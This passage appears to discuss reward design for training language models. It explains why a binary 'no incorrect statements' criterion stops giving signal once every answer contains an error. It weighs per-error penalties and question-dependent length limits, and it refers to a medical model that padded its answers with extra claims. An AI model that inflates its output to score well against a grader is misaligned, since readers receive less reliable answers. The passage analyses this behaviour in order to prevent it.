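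A single criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" favours short answers at first. If 5% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims passes 36% of the time and one with 60 claims only 5% of the time. But once a response contains one error, further errors don't lower its score, and when every response in a group contains an error, the criterion has no effect on training. A penalty for each error would avoid this, provided the judge can find the errors. For technical subjects, the judge may need a source document to check against.

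Padding is easier to penalise than falsehood because a program can measure length directly. A length limit would have left the medical model less room for extra claims, though it would not have made the remaining ones more reliable. The limit has to depend on the question, since a short answer about a drug interaction can be complete while a short research report probably isn't.
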